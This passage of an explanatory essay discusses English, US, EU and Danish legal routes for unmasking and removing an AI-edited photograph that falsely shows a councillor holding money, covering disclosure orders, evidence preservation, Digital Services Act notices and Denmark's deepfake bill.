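A court cannot award damages against an unknown forger. In England, a claimant can ask for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1974 case, which requires a company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose what it knows about the wrongdoer. The councillor could use such orders to get the first poster's account details and then, if the AI editor ran online, the toolmaker's records.

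American courts give anonymous speakers more protection. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman in Delaware wanted to identify a person who had insulted him on a website. The state's Supreme Court held that he first had to produce enough evidence, on every part of the claim within his control, to survive a motion for summary judgment. He failed because no reasonable reader would have taken the posts for statements of fact. The test protects critics from politicians who sue only to unmask them. The councillor with the folder has a better case, because a realistic photograph looks like a statement of fact and the press photograph shows that the statement is false.

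The outcome therefore depends on who kept which records. No general law makes photographers keep their originals or makers of AI picture editors keep a log of edits. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which don't include ordinary picture editors, and California's requirement to keep the first AI draft applies to police reports. Under US federal court rules, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence. A judge can tell jurors to presume that lost material was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party destroyed it to keep it from the other side.

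The councillor should write to the photographer, the platform and the toolmaker on the first day, asking them to preserve the camera file, the post and the account records. A signed original would be the strongest evidence. Requiring every toolmaker to store every user's prompts would make forgers easier to find, but it would also create a record of how millions of innocent people edited their family photographs. A short retention period, which a court could extend for a particular file, seems fairer.

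### Notices and appeals in the EU

The Digital Services Act lets anyone report illegal content to a hosting service. A notice should explain why the content is illegal and include its exact address, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The notice counts as giving the platform knowledge of the content only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice saying only "This picture is AI-edited" would fail that test, since most AI edits are lawful. A notice that attached the press photograph and explained that the money was added would be much stronger.

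If the platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the poster its reasons and disclose whether it used automated tools. Except on the smallest platforms, the poster has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. A person whose notice the platform rejected can complain too. Either can then go to an independent certified body, which normally has 90 days to decide but cannot bind the platform. Even a quick success could come too late for a newspaper if a fingerprint match blocked its genuine photograph the week before an election.

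In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about an insulting post on an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of a post and also posts with an equivalent message. Any differences from the original post must be small enough that the host does not have to make its own assessment. This test works for a slightly reworded insult, but it cannot be applied to the councillor's picture by matching fingerprints, because the two pictures are nearly the same and have opposite messages.

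### Denmark's bill on imitations

Notices would carry more weight if sharing an imitation of a person without consent were itself illegal. Denmark plans to ban this by amending its Copyright Act. An earlier draft would have taken effect on 1 July 2026 (IP Helpdesk, 2026), but no law was in place by then. On 8 October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill and hoped it would take effect at the new year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026).

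The bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent, and one of its main aims is to make platforms remove them quickly. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the earlier draft was meant to provide a legal basis for using the Digital Services Act's procedures, with protection lasting until 50 years after the person's death.

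Under the Danish bill, satire, parody and political or social criticism would remain lawful unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe told B.T. that the courts would have to draw this line and that it would be hard. Somebody had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak, and she found it intrusive even if the word "satire" appeared at the end.

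Danish experts interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Denmark leads EU push to copyright faces in fight against deepfakes* agreed that removal requests to large platforms such as Instagram and TikTok rarely work. One of them, Ask Hesby Holm, saw some promise in copyright, because artists have had more success than ordinary people in getting material removed. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, consider the Danish proposal well-intentioned but fundamentally flawed in its concept and purpose. Copyright protects works that people create, and nobody creates their own face in that sense. The practical argument for the proposal seems stronger to a victim who needs a picture removed the same day, but a politician could just as easily use a right to block imitations against a lawful one they dislike.

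The bill fits a stolen voice or an invented speech much better than it fits the envelope. In a spliced edit, the camera recorded the councillor's face and body and only the object in the hand is new, so it is doubtful whether the picture imitates the councillor at all. In a full regeneration, the model has redrawn the face, and the bill might well apply. Two pictures that misled voters in the same way could then have a different legal status because of a setting in the editing software.
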